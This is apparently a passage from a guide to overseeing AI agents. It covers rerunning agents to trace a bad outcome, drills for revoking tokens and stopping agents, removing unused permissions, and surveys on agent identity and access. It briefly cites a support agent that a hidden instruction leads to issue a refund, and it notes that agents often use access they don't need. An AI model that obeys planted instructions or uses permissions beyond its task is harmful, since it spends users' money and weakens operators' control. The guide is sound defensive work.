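Shah looks for the cause of a bad outcome by rerunning the agent many times from each step and measuring how often that outcome recurs. For example, a support agent might read a hidden instruction, decide to issue a refund and then call the refund tool. The decision, rather than the tool call, is the last step at which a new choice can still change the outcome. The method found the planted cause in artificial runs, but its demonstrations used simulated tools. Investigators should also use simulated tools so that no rerun makes a real payment.

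### Drills for stopping an agent

Operators should practice revoking tokens under time pressure to learn how long it takes. During each drill, a test run should send one harmless request per second, so that the log shows when the server last accepted one.

| Drill | Time to measure | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the case agent | From the order to the last accepted request in any run | Scheduled runs stop and clerks can keep working |
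| Revoke one run's token | From the order to the last request accepted with it | The translation agent's token stops too, but Ana's other work continues |
| Ban version 7 | From the order to the last payment released under it | No new run starts on it, and queued payments stop |

The team should also measure the time from the first alarm to the order. If the server takes 20 seconds but staff take 40 minutes to find someone authorized to act, faster software won't help much. At least one drill should take place at 2 a.m., when the scheduled runs start.

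The drill should include a broken connection to the service that makes access decisions. In Fatmi's benchmark, the software refused or deferred all 200 actions during timeouts and emergency stops. The benchmark ran on one computer, so an operator with several servers needs its own figures. The drill should also include restoring service, since staff who fear they can't restart the agent will hesitate to stop it.

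### Removing rights nobody uses

Every three months, someone should compare the agent's permissions with the log. If no run has called the translation agent in that time, the designer can remove the permission to call it and watch for refusals. A clerk can handle the occasional foreign letter. Some rarely used rights are worth keeping, such as an administrator's right to impose a ban.

Agents often use access they don't need, so use alone doesn't justify keeping a permission. A reviewer should sample runs and check whether each call contributed to the task, such as issuing a refund. The review should also cover mandates whose sponsor has left, accounts of retired agents, and tools that a developer connected for a test.

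### Signs of failure

Four patterns in the records suggest that the design has started to slip:

| Sign | How to find it | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shared accounts | One login with several agents, or with people and agents | Someone reused an account to save time |
| Refusals followed by wider grants | A role change within days of repeated refusals | A manager widened the role instead of adding a narrow tool |
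| "Latest" in a run record | A policy entry without an exact version and hash | One component bypasses the pin |
| Temporary rights without an end date | An empty expiry field | An exception became permanent |

A wider grant after a refusal may be justified, so the reviewer should check who asked for it and whether something narrower would have worked.

Shared accounts appear to be common. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Respondents could choose more than one answer about how their agents identify themselves: 43% said they use shared or generic service accounts, 36% said they have their own dedicated identities, and 31% said they use human users' identities. Even in a perfectly random sample of this size, the 43% figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Aembit,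 which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

In Baron's report on the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 68% of organisations did not say they could "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's, but some of them may manage it fairly well. The Alliance, an industry body, announced that more than two thirds can't clearly distinguish them, which seems to overstate the result. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or initiator.

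A second survey by the same body, commissioned in autumn 2025 by the identity software company Strata Identity, was less encouraging. Only 28% of respondents said they could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all environments (Strata Identity, 2026). This question set a higher standard than the first survey's, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Of Baron's respondents, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, but this measures professional opinion, not the number of unnecessary permissions. Nine percent said they rarely or never replace the credentials their agents use, and 33% didn't know how often they do. These are the closest figures for rights without an end date. Only 29% were very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, and 7% had no clear way to do it. Neither survey's published figures cover pinned policy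 versions or wider grants after refusals, so an operator has to count those in its own records.
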